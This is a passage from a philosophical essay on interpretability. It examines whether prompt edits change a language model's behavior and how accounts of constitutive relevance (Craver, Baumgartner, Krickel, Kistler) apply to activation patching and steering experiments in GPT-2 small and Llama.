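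An experimenter who cares about emitted tokens can still keep chance from affecting a comparison between prompts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records the random numbers from one run and reuses them after changing the prompt. Any difference in the text then comes from the prompt. But the second run's output also depends partly on the sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two samplers can give every token the same probability and still differ in which token they would have emitted had the prompt been different and the random numbers the same. The distribution doesn't depend on the sampler, which is a good reason to let y stand for the distribution.

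### Instructions and queries

So far the mapping has been the one sense of "behavior" that no prompt can touch. Changes of task put pressure on this. Suppose a prompt has two parts, an instruction p and a query q, so that

y = f(w, (p, q))

If p is "Translate into French" and q is "cheese", a capable model answers "fromage". Now keep the instruction and vary only the query. The model computes a function of the query alone, which we can write as

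g_p(q) = f(w, (p, q))

If p becomes "Translate into German", the answer to "cheese" becomes "Käse". The weights are the same, but the two functions are different because they give different answers to the same query. An experimenter who changed the instruction could fairly say that she had changed how the model maps words to translations.

She could also fairly say that she hadn't changed the mapping, and the two statements are consistent because they concern different systems. The weights alone take whole prompts as inputs, and no prompt can alter which prediction they give for each prompt. If we treat the weights and an instruction as one system, its inputs are queries, and a new instruction can change the predictions for the same queries. So whether a prompt contrast changes the mapping depends on whether we count the instruction as part of the system.

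This argument rests entirely on definitions, so no experiment on a model could refute it, and we learn nothing from it about any particular model. It also works wherever we divide the prompt into instruction and query. For example, we could call everything up to the giver's name in the Mary-and-John sentence the instruction and call "gave a drink to" the query. The "Alice" edit would then change a mapping from endings to predictions, which is true but doesn't seem worth saying.

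Adding 3 and 4 on a pocket calculator is the same as applying the function "add 3" to 4, and typing 5 instead of 3 gives the function "add 5". Nobody would say that typing 5 changed the calculator. Many calculators also have a switch between degrees and radians. The sine of 90 is 1 in degrees and about 0.89 in radians, and people do say that the switch changes what the sine key does. The mathematics is the same in both cases, since fixing either the number or the switch position gives a function of the remaining input. But the switch stays in one position over many calculations, so users regard it as part of the machine's state and not as part of the sum.

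Some instructions are a lot like the switch. Companies often place the same instructions before every conversation with a chatbot, and users who never see them experience the result as the chatbot's character. Transformers add to the resemblance because their attention heads can't use later tokens. When the instruction comes first, the activations at its positions are the same whatever query follows. While the model processes the query, its heads use those activations much as they use the weights, since both are already fixed.

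A mathematical result also makes the line between prompt and weights look less firm. For a block with an attention layer and an MLP, *Learning without training* (2025) proves that the block's output stays exactly the same if some of the context is removed and the MLP's weights are changed in a particular way. The weight change has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to designs like that of Google's Gemma models.

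The computer runs the original weights on the full prompt, so the instruction doesn't actually change them. The altered weights belong to a different computation that would have given the same result. The proofs show that the two descriptions give the same result for a given computation, but not that one altered set of weights could replace the instruction on every query. We would need that to equate the instruction with a new mapping. The experimenter still has to choose between the two descriptions.

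### Is Paris in England?

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, ran an experiment that closely fits the split between instruction and query. Each prompt had a context containing a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", then an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone, and then a question, such as "Where is Paris?". The right answer was "France" under the first instruction and "England" under the second. The prompts in a pair differed only in the instruction, so the contrast was unusually clean.

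The team used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B, which reached accuracies of 85–95% after fine-tuning on the task. A question counted as correct only if the model's greedy answers were right under both instructions, so a model that always answered from the context would get half of the individual prompts right and still score zero. In effect, the score measured whether the instruction changed the function in the right way.

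Write c for the context and q for the question. For a model that does the task perfectly, the two functions are:

- g_ignore(c, q) = the answer the model learned in training
- g_rely(c, q) = the answer stated in c

If the experimenter changes "England" to "Spain" in the context, g_rely gives "Spain" and g_ignore still gives "France". The functions differ in whether they depend on the context, which is a bigger difference than a change of answer on one question.

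What the instruction changed depends on the sense of "behavior". The output changed from "England" to "France". The model answered a question about Paris on both runs, but it answered from the context on only one. It went through a different process on each run. The mapping from whole prompts to predictions stayed the same, while the mapping from contexts and questions to predictions changed.

Minder and colleagues then looked for where the instruction takes effect. In the fine-tuned Llama, they took the attention layers' outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction and copied them into a run with the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. But the answer from the context mostly appeared in the model's intermediate states only after layer 24. So the copied outputs probably encoded which source to use, and later layers retrieved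 the answer.

They went on to find a single direction in the residual stream at layer 16 that seems to carry this decision. Let h be the stream at the last token, written as a list of numbers, and let u be a list of the same length that picks out the direction. The amount of u in h is one number, u·h. The team chose u so that exchanging this number between the two runs of a pair would switch the answers. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the number themselves:

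new h = h − (u·h)u + ku

with k = 6 for relying on the context and k = −6 for ignoring it. Steered in this way, the model scored 83%, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

The same direction also worked in the version of Llama that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task. With no worked examples in the prompt, that version scored 73% when steered, far above its score with written instructions. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the direction. It also eases the concern that the search for u would have found something that worked in any model, though that concern has some basis because the team selected u for its power to switch answers. Across versions of Llama, the more clearly the two instructions separated the values of u·h, the better the model did on the task (a correlation of 0.908). The basic Llama model, which has no training in following instructions, scored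 0% when steered without examples, though it did very well with ten examples in the prompt. The team found similar directions in Mistral and Gemma.

The number at layer 16 looks a lot like the degrees-and-radians switch. It has two positions, and with the prompt held fixed, each position gives a different function from contexts and questions to answers. This makes it more natural to treat the instruction as a setting of the system. But in an ordinary run the model computes the number from the prompt, as it computes every other activation, so someone who counts the instruction as input can describe the number as an intermediate step in f. The experiment shows how the instruction has its effect, and this is compatible with treating the instruction as either a setting or an input.

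Setting k is also a bottom-up experiment, unlike changing "ignore" to "rely on" in the prompt. The two gave similar results, but the 12-point gap suggests that either the written instruction does more than set k, or a fixed value of 6 or −6 is a crude substitute for what the model computes.

### Separating a request from a story

The context sensitivity study used one choice between two instructions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) looked for a similar division across many kinds of task that involve retrieving something from a text. They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They describe each prompt as a request R and a context C, and write the right answer as R(C), treating the request as a function applied to the context.

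Suppose one prompt has a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, and another has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The experimenter copies the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the Valencia prompt, into the run on the Bob prompt. If the copied state encodes only the request for the city, the model should answer "Paris", the city in Bob's story, even though the right answers to the two prompts are "Valencia" and "Bob".

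In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 32 layers, the result depended on where the team made the copy. Before layer 13, the copy had no effect, and the model still answered "Bob". Around layers 15 and 16, the model gave the combined answer ("Paris") as reliably as it normally gave right answers. After layer 27, it mostly gave the answer to the prompt the state came from ("Valencia"). So at the last token, the middle layers seem to hold the request before the later layers retrieve the answer. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the combined answer received at least 70% of the probability that right answers normally received. The main exceptions were large models on an abstract pattern-copying task.

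The combined answer is strong evidence that the copied state did not already contain an answer, because such a state would have produced "Valencia". The copying also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after, so the state appears to reflect the question's meaning rather than its position.

It is less clear that the request should be the function and the story its input, as in the notation R(C), because we could equally say that a story determines a function from questions to answers. When the story comes first, the order of processing even favors this second description, since the activations at the story's positions are already in place when the model reaches the question. The copying experiment doesn't decide between the two descriptions. In the altered run, the last position had the state from one prompt and the earlier positions had the states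 from the other, which we can describe equally well as giving the Bob story a new question or giving the Valencia question a new story. The experiment does show that the model keeps the request and the story separate for part of the pass, so dividing a prompt between them is less arbitrary than dividing the Mary-and-John sentence after the giver's name.

A clean split between layers need not give a clean split between heads. Variengien and Winsor found that the heads that retrieved the answer in Pythia-2.8b varied with superficial details of the prompt. One head in layer 22 retrieved the city when it was Cusco but made no significant direct contribution for other cities. They call these findings preliminary because they studied one model on one task. If the findings hold up, a researcher could fix the request "What is the city of the story?" and get a well-defined mapping from stories to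 cities that no single set of heads carries out.

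## The argument that a whole cannot be changed apart from its parts

Of the four senses of "behavior", the process most clearly has attention heads among its parts, so it is a natural choice for applying Craver's test, which is about parts and wholes. But according to a well-known argument, nobody can carry out the top-down half of the test on a whole of this kind. Baumgartner and Gebharter give a detailed version in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*.

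Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in those cells drops, their tissue collapses, and the leaf folds. A botanist who wants to show that the potassium release is part of the folding might touch the plant and record the ions. On Craver's account, the botanist has intervened on the folding and observed one of its parts. The argument against this has four steps.

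1. The potassium release is part of the folding.
2. To pass the top-down test, the botanist needs an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium release.
3. An ideal intervention on the folding can affect the potassium release only by way of the folding.
4. Nothing can affect the potassium release in that way.

If all four steps are true, the potassium release can't pass the test, and neither can any other part of any mechanism. The first is what the botanist hopes to show, the second is Craver's condition, and the third comes from Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention. The fourth needs a defense and rests on two assumptions.

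The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a whole can't change unless at least one of its parts changes, which philosophers call supervenience. For example, a leaf can't fold differently while every cell does what it did before. The second is that wholes and their parts don't cause each other. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause speaking its first half. Most philosophers of mechanisms likewise deny that the leaf's folding and its cells' release of potassium cause each other, because the two overlap in space and time.

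The touch causes the folding and also changes the potassium release, and other events could do the same. Baumgartner and Gebharter find three ways in which such a cause, the folding, and the potassium release could be connected.

| Structure | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Touch → folding → potassium release | The whole would cause its own part |
| Touch → potassium release → folding | The part would cause the whole |
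| Folding ← touch → potassium release | The touch affects the release by a route that bypasses the folding, so it is not an ideal intervention |

They conclude that the third structure is correct and that the touch is a common cause of the folding and the release. This makes the touch a "fat-handed" intervention, one that affects its target along more than one path. A more delicate touch wouldn't avoid this, because anything that changes the folding must also change some part of it. Some causes of the folding might work through a different part and leave the potassium unchanged. These could count as ideal interventions with respect to the potassium, but because the potassium wouldn't change, the botanist would have no evidence that it was a part of the folding.

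How bad this is for Craver depends on how we read his test. Baumgartner and Gebharter read it as necessary and sufficient, in which case nothing is a component of a mechanism. If it is only sufficient, as Craver and his colleagues insist, mechanisms can still have components, but the test can never identify one. Baumgartner and Casini call the first result absurd and the second vacuous.

Kistler credits the argument to Felipe Romero as well. Romero's version is a set of three claims that seem unable to be true together:

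- X causes Y if and only if some ideal intervention on X changes Y.
- Ideal interventions on a component change the mechanism, and ideal interventions on the mechanism change the component.
- Mechanisms and their components don't cause each other.

The first two claims together imply that the folding and the potassium release cause each other, which contradicts the third. Romero resolves this by keeping the first and third claims and rewriting the second, so that the experiments that reveal components are fat-handed rather than ideal.

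### A prompt edit as a common cause

The argument is easier to check on a transformer than on a plant, because we can write down the whole and its parts. Imagine a tiny model with two components. The first has activation a = x, where x is the input, and the second has activation b = 2a. The process on any run is the list

P = (a, b)

With an input of 1, P is (1, 2), and with an input of 3, P is (3, 6). An experimenter who switches the input from 1 to 3 changes the process, but she doesn't change a by changing P. P changes because its entries change, and a is one of those entries, so she can't first set P to (3, 6) and then see whether a changes.

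GPT-2 small differs only in having a much longer list. When "Alice" replaces the second "John", the process changes because individual activations change. So the edit is related to the process and a head's activation as the touch is related to the folding and the potassium. The edit also shows that the whole can change while a given part doesn't, because activations at the first nine positions stay the same. An experimenter who recorded a head there would see no difference.

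When a changes, the second component, b, changes because one part influences the other, without that influence passing through the process P. Someone might object that b is still responding to a change in P, but it is responding only to the change in a.

The phrase "common cause" is a little misleading here because it suggests effects that can be changed separately. If a drug lowers a fever and upsets the stomach, a doctor could in principle treat one effect and leave the other, but nobody can hold P fixed while varying a. Baumgartner and Casini report that Woodward rejects the phrase for this reason. They reply that readers can say "two-path cause" instead. By their count, the prompt's paths to P and to a are different because P and a are different variables.

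This way of counting seems artificial for a forward pass. The computer calculates a and b but doesn't calculate P as a further step, so there is no second route of influence. But the argument doesn't depend on a second route. The edit fails to be an ideal intervention because it plainly affects a without going through P first.

The same reasoning applies to ablation. Overwriting a head's activation a is close to an ideal intervention when the effect of interest is the logit difference, but if the effect of interest is the process P, overwriting a changes P directly, because a is one of P's entries. Baumgartner and Casini argue more generally in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* that anything that makes a difference to both a whole and its part is a common cause of the two changes, whichever one the experimenter intended. So if the behavior is the process, neither half of Craver's test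 uses ideal interventions.

### Letting the whole and its parts change together

Woodward himself has suggested relaxing the third step. Under the revised conditions he published in 2015, which Kistler quotes, an intervention on X may also change whatever X supervenes on and still count as reaching Y through X. This is reasonable because an experimenter who changes P can't avoid changing its entries, and it seems unfair to count that as a flaw in her experiment. By contrast, when doctors give patients an inert pill, the attention that comes with it does spoil the experiment, because they could have given the attention without the pill. By the relaxed standard, the "Alice" edit is an intervention on the process with respect to any head that it changes.

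But Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, so relaxing the definition of an intervention also relaxes the definition of causation. On the revised theory as Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, X causes Y if a relaxed intervention on X changes Y while other variables stay fixed, apart from those on the causal path and those that X or Y supervenes on. In the tiny model, the new input counts as a relaxed intervention on P, and a changes, so P causes a. Overwriting a changes P, so a also causes P. Every whole would then cause its parts and be caused by them, which contradicts the assumption that constitution isn't a kind of causation. Kistler mentions Thomas Blanchard's related worry that, on the relaxed theory, whole systems count as causing effects that only their parts produce.

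Baumgartner and Gebharter's remedy is to add the condition that X can cause Y only if at least one possible intervention changes X strictly before Y changes. Since a whole and its parts change over the same period, they no longer count as causing each other. For a forward pass, whether the remedy works depends on when we say the process changed. It works if the change takes up the whole pass. But if we date the change to the first activation that differs, it comes before the change in any later head, and the process would again count as a cause of that head.

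Another remedy is to allow causation only between wholly distinct events, which rules out causation between a whole and its parts. Krickel prefers this remedy in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Baumgartner and Casini reject it because neither Woodward nor Craver imposes such a restriction, and because a theory that did couldn't be applied to the sets of variables that mechanistic explanations need. They also think a theory of causation may be circular if it requires variables to be causally distinct.

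Either remedy makes the top-down test coherent, but the test then provides much less evidence. If the touch causes both the folding and the potassium release, that explains why the two change together, and the botanist need not suppose that one is part of the other. In a transformer, no experiment is needed to show that a is part of P, because a is an entry in P by definition. But if a researcher describes the behavior less finely, for example as "picking out the recipient", whether a given head is part of it is an open question. The head and the behavior may change together only because both depend on the prompt.

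Bert Leuridan accepts the conclusion the others try to avoid. According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, he holds that a component's relevance to its mechanism is a special kind of causal relevance that runs in both directions. They agree that this blocks the argument, because the argument can then no longer exclude the first two structures in the table. But his view requires instantaneous causal loops, which most philosophers of mechanisms are unwilling to accept.

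Kistler thinks it isn't obvious that parts can't cause wholes, but he leaves the question open. Lewis's principle is about collections, which exist whenever their members do. The atoms of a molecule could exist without the bonds that make them a molecule, so perhaps they aren't its parts in Lewis's sense.

A forward pass is unlikely to contain such loops. The program computes each activation from the tokens, the weights and earlier activations, which completely determine its value. No step takes the whole process as input. We could still draw an arrow from the process back to the head, but it wouldn't help us predict anything.

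Craver, Glennan and Povich instead give up the second step. They now ask the experimenter only to set the whole's input condition and look for components that lie causally between input and output, not to intervene on the whole itself.

### The No De-Coupling account

Baumgartner and Casini accept the argument and build a theory on it, which they call the No De-Coupling account. They reason that if nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, then this inseparability distinguishes constitution from causation.

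Let Ψ be the phenomenon, V the set of variables under study, and Φ a smaller set within V that contains the candidate components. In Baumgartner and Casini's latest statement, something is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if it belongs to some set Φ that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** What the members of Φ do is part of Ψ in space and time.
- **Coupling.** Anything in V that causes Ψ also causes some member of Φ, by a separate path.
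- **Minimality.** Removing any member of Φ would break the coupling.
- **No De-Coupling.** The coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to V.

Their example is a moving car whose components are the engine, the axle and the wheels. A crash can stop the car and bend the ashtray inside it at the same time, but the crash also damages the engine. A set that contains the engine, the axle and the wheels is therefore coupled to the car's movement with or without the ashtray, so Minimality excludes the ashtray.

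The fourth condition covers causes that nobody has found yet, so no finite number of experiments can establish it. Two models predict the same data in every experiment run so far: one in which the candidates are parts of Ψ, and one in which they only share its causes. Baumgartner and Casini prefer the first because it explains why every attempt to separate Ψ from the candidates has failed, whereas the second makes this a coincidence. They hold that no single experiment could replace this inference to the best explanation, even under ideal conditions.

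Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that this describes memory research better than Craver's test does. Neuroscientists suspect that memory depends on long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in how strongly one neuron affects another. They take the experiments to support this because researchers have repeatedly failed to separate memory from potentiation. Şerban and Holm also say that surprisingly few studies manipulate a learning or memory task to see what happens to the potentiation. If so, researchers rarely run the top-down half of Craver's test in the field he used to illustrate it.

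Under this account, a prompt contrast is instead an attempt to break the coupling. Suppose a researcher proposes that GPT-2 small picks out the recipient using the name movers and the heads that link the second "John" to the first. She would try many prompt edits that stop the model from picking out the recipient, and look for one that leaves all of these heads unchanged. If she found one, the proposed set would be wrong, although any head in it might still belong to a different set that passes the test. If she tried a wide variety of edits and found none, she would have some support for her proposal.

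That support would be weak if it came from prompt contrasts alone. Almost any prompt edit that changes the prediction probably also changes the activation of every late head at the last position, at least slightly. Judging by prompt edits alone, every cause of the behavior would then also change a late head that has nothing to do with names, so that head would meet Coupling by itself. It would also meet Minimality, because a set with one member has no unnecessary members. To show that the head isn't coupled to the behavior, the researcher needs to change the behavior without affecting the head, for example by ablating a name mover in the same layer. So the No De-Coupling account depends on interventions inside the model, just as Craver's test does.

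It also depends heavily on what we take Ψ to be. Suppose Ψ is the complete process P, including every activation. An experimenter can overwrite one component's activation and hold all the later ones at their original values. P then changes only in that place, so any set that leaves out that component fails Coupling. The same test works for every component, so all of them would be constitutively relevant. This doesn't help someone looking for a circuit, because a circuit is supposed to leave out most of the model.

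If Ψ is the logit difference, the heads fail Parthood, because they finish computing before the logit difference exists. The account needs a description that ignores most activations but still refers to something that heads can be part of. "Picking out the recipient" may be such a description, but before running any experiment, the researcher would have to decide which changes to the process count as changes to what that phrase describes.

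### Krickel's objections

Krickel criticizes all accounts that define components by common causes, but some of her objections apply only to particular versions. For example, if someone smashes a moving car with a huge hammer, the car stops and the windshield breaks. Krickel argues that Baumgartner and Gebharter's account can't explain why the windshield isn't a component of the car's driving, because that account requires only that every intervention on the driving change at least one member of the set. The No De-Coupling account can explain it, since Minimality excludes the windshield for the same reason it excludes the ashtray.

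Another objection applies only to Romero, who requires that every intervention on a component also change the whole. Krickel points out that the same behavior can often come about in different ways. A small change to a head's activation, for example, might leave the model's preferred name unchanged. Baumgartner and his co-authors avoid this problem by allowing a part to change without changing the whole.

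Background conditions raise a harder problem. A person can't complete the beginning of a word unless her heart is beating, but her heart isn't part of the mechanism for completing words. Craver could exclude the heart because giving someone a word to complete doesn't change her heartbeat. Krickel argues that common-cause accounts can't exclude it, since an intervention on the heart also affects the task. Minimality may help again, because stopping the heart also stops the neurons from firing, so the set of neurons stays coupled to the task even when the heart is left out of the set.

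But Craver's explanation relied on a difference between top-down and bottom-up experiments, and Krickel is right that these accounts eliminate that difference. If every informative intervention affects the whole and its parts at once, editing a prompt and ablating a head are the same kind of experiment. In practice they differ, because editing a prompt sets tokens, while ablating a head sets activations.

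She also doubts that scientists make the inference these accounts require. Each experiment has a simple explanation in terms of common causes, so it isn't clear what justifies looking for a further relation. Şerban and Holm's study of memory research is a partial answer, though it covers only one field.

For transformers, I find her complaint about using a single variable for the phenomenon the most persuasive. The electrical signal in a nerve cell rises, peaks and declines, then the cell needs time to recover, and different components matter for different phases. If one variable stands for the whole signal, a researcher can learn that a component matters but not which phase it matters for. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, some heads link the two mentions of John and others copy Mary's name into the prediction. Finding that both kinds of head are coupled to "picking out the recipient" wouldn't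 reveal which kind does which job.

A defender could use a separate variable for each stage, but would then have to search for couplings again at every stage. Krickel's account divides the phenomenon into stages from the start and looks for causal relations between the stages and the components.

### Kistler's level-specific experiments

In 2020, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proposed a narrower kind of fat-handed intervention. It must change the whole and the part at the same time, and it may directly cause at most one change at each level below the whole. Kistler objects that real mechanisms rarely allow this. When something touches a worm's head, several sensory neurons respond in parallel, and the neurons further along respond only indirectly. A prompt edit has the same problem, because all twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer receive the edited word at once.

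Kistler's alternative starts from the idea that experiments never detect constitution directly. Each one detects a causal relation between an earlier event and a later one. But the events can be at different levels, and experimenters use methods suited to each. To study how the worm backs up, they touch its head with an instrument of about the same size as the head, measure a single neuron with an electrode, and watch the worm through a magnifying glass. Kistler calls interventions and measurements of this sort level-specific. A top-down experiment then has three steps:

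1. At time t₁, set the input condition of the whole (touch the head).
2. At t₂, measure the component (record from the neuron).
3. At t₃, measure the output condition of the whole (see whether the worm backs up).

In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher sets the component's activity and measures the output condition slightly later. If she is inhibiting the component, she sets the input condition first.

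The researcher uses the results to build a small causal model for each candidate component. She then merges these models into one and adds the constitution relations, which she infers from location and timing. The component has to be inside the whole, and its activity has to fall between the input and the output. She never needs an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to its part, so the incoherence argument doesn't apply.

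A forward pass fits the timing very well, since the tokens come first, the head's activation later and the logits last. The distinction between levels is harder to apply. A probe for touching a worm is a different instrument from an electrode, but editing a prompt and overwriting an activation both involve setting numbers in a computer. The edited word's embedding is also both an early stage of the whole model's input and what the first layer's heads receive, so it is unclear whether a change to it belongs to the level of the model or of its heads.

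The conditions on space and time don't rule out many components either, because every head in GPT-2 small is inside the model and runs between the prompt and the prediction. Kistler describes the proposal as a raw sketch, and applying it to transformers would mean choosing components almost entirely through causal experiments. A prompt contrast could supply one of the causal links those experiments need, the one from the model's input to the head.

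## Setting the input and looking between input and output

Kistler's experimenter sets the input condition and never acts on the worm's reversal as a whole. In *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, Harinen (2014) had already analyzed Craver's test this way. He starts from Craver's remark that we intervene on an activity by providing the conditions under which it regularly occurs. On this reading, an activity is a regularity linking an input condition to an output condition, so describing it takes two variables, ψ-in and ψ-out. Each is 1 when its condition is present and 0 when absent.

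With a third variable, φ, for the component, both halves of the test become ordinary causal experiments. The top-down half tests whether changing ψ-in changes φ, and the bottom-up half tests whether changing φ changes ψ-out. As with Kistler's experiments, the incoherence argument therefore doesn't apply.

In Harinen's example of a bicycle brake, ψ-in is the force on the lever, φ is the movement of the cable, and ψ-out is the pads pressing on the rim. Clamping the cable while someone squeezes the lever uses all three variables. Some components show their effect only in this arrangement, because blocking them makes no difference without the input.

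Harinen still needs Woodward's relaxed standard for interventions, because the inputs he has in mind consist of smaller events. The arrival of a signal at a nerve cell, for instance, consists of neurotransmitter molecules binding to perhaps a thousand receptors, and no experimenter can change the arrival without also changing what happens at the receptors. The relaxed standard allows an intervention to change both. Harinen accepts the consequence that an event at the level of the whole cell can cause a single gate in its membrane to open. Krickel objects that this turns explanation by parts into explanation by earlier causes.

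Transformers make this easier because editing the tokens already meets Woodward's original standard for an intervention. The experimenter needs the relaxed standard only when the input condition is a property of the text, such as whether a name repeats, and even then only for the tokens, not for any attention head.

### Four conditions for a component

Craver and colleagues built on Harinen's analysis in 2021. They list four results that together are enough to establish that a component is relevant, and they call the method matched interlevel experiments. For a touch neuron in the worm, the results are:

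- Inhibition: tapping the head while blocking the neuron prevents or alters the reversal (ψ-in on, φ off, ψ-out off).
- Stimulation: driving the neuron with current makes the worm reverse (φ on, ψ-out on).
- Recording: when a tap on the head makes the worm reverse, the neuron fires (ψ-in on, ψ-out on, φ on).
- Matching: the activity that the experimenter blocks or drives is of the same kind as the activity she records, and the values overlap.

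They drop Craver's separate requirement that the component be part of the whole, because anything on the route from tap to reversal is already part of the process.

The matching condition is the new one, and it guards against two mistakes. The first is confusing two kinds of activity. Suppose an experimenter records the neuron firing in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm. She then drives the neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. Both activities might be called "activation", but she tested a different activity from the one she recorded. The second mistake is confusing different amounts of the same activity. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and making the neuron fire much too fast can kill it, but brushing the worm's head can't kill the neuron. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities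 are of the same kind or when their values overlap enough.

When recording, the experimenter also has to check that the output occurs on the runs she records. For GPT-2 small, this means setting aside the sentences the model gets wrong. Craver and colleagues argue that the common description of such experiments as correlational is only half true, because the experimenter sets the input and so learns that it drives the neuron on occasions when the worm reverses.

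To Baumgartner and Gebharter's three ways of connecting a touch, a whole and its part, Craver and colleagues add a fourth:

tap → input condition → … → neuron fires → … → output condition

Every causal arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, and none connects the whole to its part. This answers the charge that the experiment is incoherent, though critics can still object that the experimenter has not intervened on the phenomenon itself.

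### Causal betweenness

According to Craver and colleagues, the four conditions describe evidence that the component lies causally between the input condition and the output condition. The input helps produce the component's activity, which helps produce the output. On their view, being relevant to a phenomenon consists in lying between its input and output in this way.

In 1956 Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness in terms of probability. Roughly, B is between A and C if C is more likely given B than given A, and if A provides no further information about C once we know B. Salmon objected that an intermediate step can make the outcome less likely. For example, a shot may go in off the referee's head even though the deflection made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process that leads from A through B to C. Experimental results are evidence of this process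 but don't constitute it.

This matters for the Mary-and-John sentence because two heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, work against the right answer. They attend to the recipient's name and lower its score, and replacing their output with their output on an uninformative prompt raises the logit difference. A definition that requires the middle step to make the outcome more likely would exclude them. The process view can include them, as it includes the referee's head. But the stimulation condition can't establish that they belong, because stimulating such a head more strongly moves the model away from "Mary". The four conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so whether these heads belong remains open.

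Each experiment tests only one part of the route from the prompt to the output, so whether the conditions are sufficient remains an open question. Position alone doesn't rule out any heads, so the experiments have to show that a difference in the prompt affects the output through the head.

### Acting on an early stage

Krickel keeps the idea that the experimenter acts on the phenomenon, but has her act on only part of it. Her example is a mouse in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden under the surface. The mouse's navigation has stages: it enters the pool, swims one way, turns, and finds the platform. Krickel calls these temporal parts. Each involves the same thing as the whole phenomenon (the mouse) but takes up only some of the time. The navigation also has spatial parts, such as the activity of the hippocampus, which involve something inside the mouse.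 On her account, a component's activity is relevant if and only if

- it is a spatial part of the phenomenon,
- some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it, and
- some temporal part of the phenomenon is an effect of it.

Putting the mouse in at a different place changes what its hippocampus does later, and disturbing the hippocampus changes when the mouse finds the platform, so the hippocampus counts as relevant. The stomach normally fails both causal conditions. But Krickel's definition applies to individual occurrences, and she accepts that one odd mouse might have a stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves fast and affects its swimming by growling, which would make the stomach relevant for that mouse.

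In this account, causes and effects are always events that don't overlap, so a whole never causes its own part. As Krickel points out in a comment on *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, this means that the phenomenon and the component change at different times, which may not fit cases like a car's wheels turning while the car moves. This problem doesn't arise for a forward pass, because the model computes its layers in a fixed order.

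The text of a prompt exists before GPT-2 small's forward pass and isn't something the model does, so by Krickel's definition it can't be a temporal part of the model's behavior. Looking up an embedding for each token is something the model does during the pass, and editing the text changes that lookup. If the lookup is a stage of completing the sentence, an experimenter who edits the prompt has changed the behavior at its beginning, much as someone changes a mouse's swim by starting it from the other side of the pool. If the lookup comes before the behavior, she has changed only a cause of it. Craver and colleagues place the input condition outside the process, though they also describe the process as beginning with it.

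For most heads, it makes no difference whether the lookup is a stage of the behavior, because the prompt affects the head and the head affects what comes later either way. It does matter for heads in the first layer, such as the one in GPT-2 small that links the second "John" to the first. If the lookup is a stage of the behavior, that head has an earlier stage to respond to and can satisfy Krickel's second condition. If the behavior begins with the first layer's heads, nothing earlier in the behavior causes what this head does. Krickel handles such cases by dividing the first stage more finely until some part of it comes before the component. That is easy with a mouse but harder with a layer whose heads all start from the same input.

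The two accounts also call for different prompts. To reach general claims, Krickel would compare two instances of the same behavior that begin differently, such as two mice that enter the pool at different points. For GPT-2 small, the equivalent is to swap a word in the prompt, because the model still has a recipient to pick out. The "Alice" prompt doesn't fit Krickel's comparison, though Craver and colleagues can still use it as a control.

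### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians already had tools for measuring causal mediation, in which some or all of a cause's effect passes through something in between. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. A doctor might want to know how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. Craver and colleagues describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation.

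Let Y(x, z) be the output when the prompt is x and a component has the value z, and let z(x) be the value the component takes by itself on prompt x. For an original prompt x₀ and an altered prompt x₁,

total effect = Y(x₁, z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, z(x₀))

indirect effect = Y(x₀, z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, z(x₀))

direct effect = Y(x₁, z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, z(x₀))

Comparing a model's outputs on two prompts measures the total effect of changing the prompt. Activation patching measures the indirect effect through one component by keeping the prompt fixed and setting that component to the value it would have had under the other prompt. Changing the prompt while holding the component at its original value measures the direct effect.

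The direct and indirect effects needn't add up to the total effect. For example, let z = 2x, let the output be x times z, and change x from 1 to 3. The output goes from 2 to 18, a total effect of 16. Keeping x at 1 and setting z to 6 gives an output of 6, so the indirect effect is 4. Changing x to 3 and keeping z at 2 also gives an output of 6, so the direct effect is 4. The remaining 8 arises only when x and z change together.

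These quantities correspond closely to the four conditions. A stimulation experiment measures the indirect effect by putting the component into the state that another prompt would have produced. An inhibition experiment measures the total effect minus the direct effect, which is how much of the change disappears when the component can't respond. In the toy case this difference is 12 and the indirect effect is only 4, so the two measurements are not interchangeable.

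A patch with a nonzero indirect effect also shows that the component recorded the change of prompt, since an identical value would have changed nothing. The patched value comes from a real run, which satisfies most of the matching condition, but the researcher still has to check that the output condition occurred on that run.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

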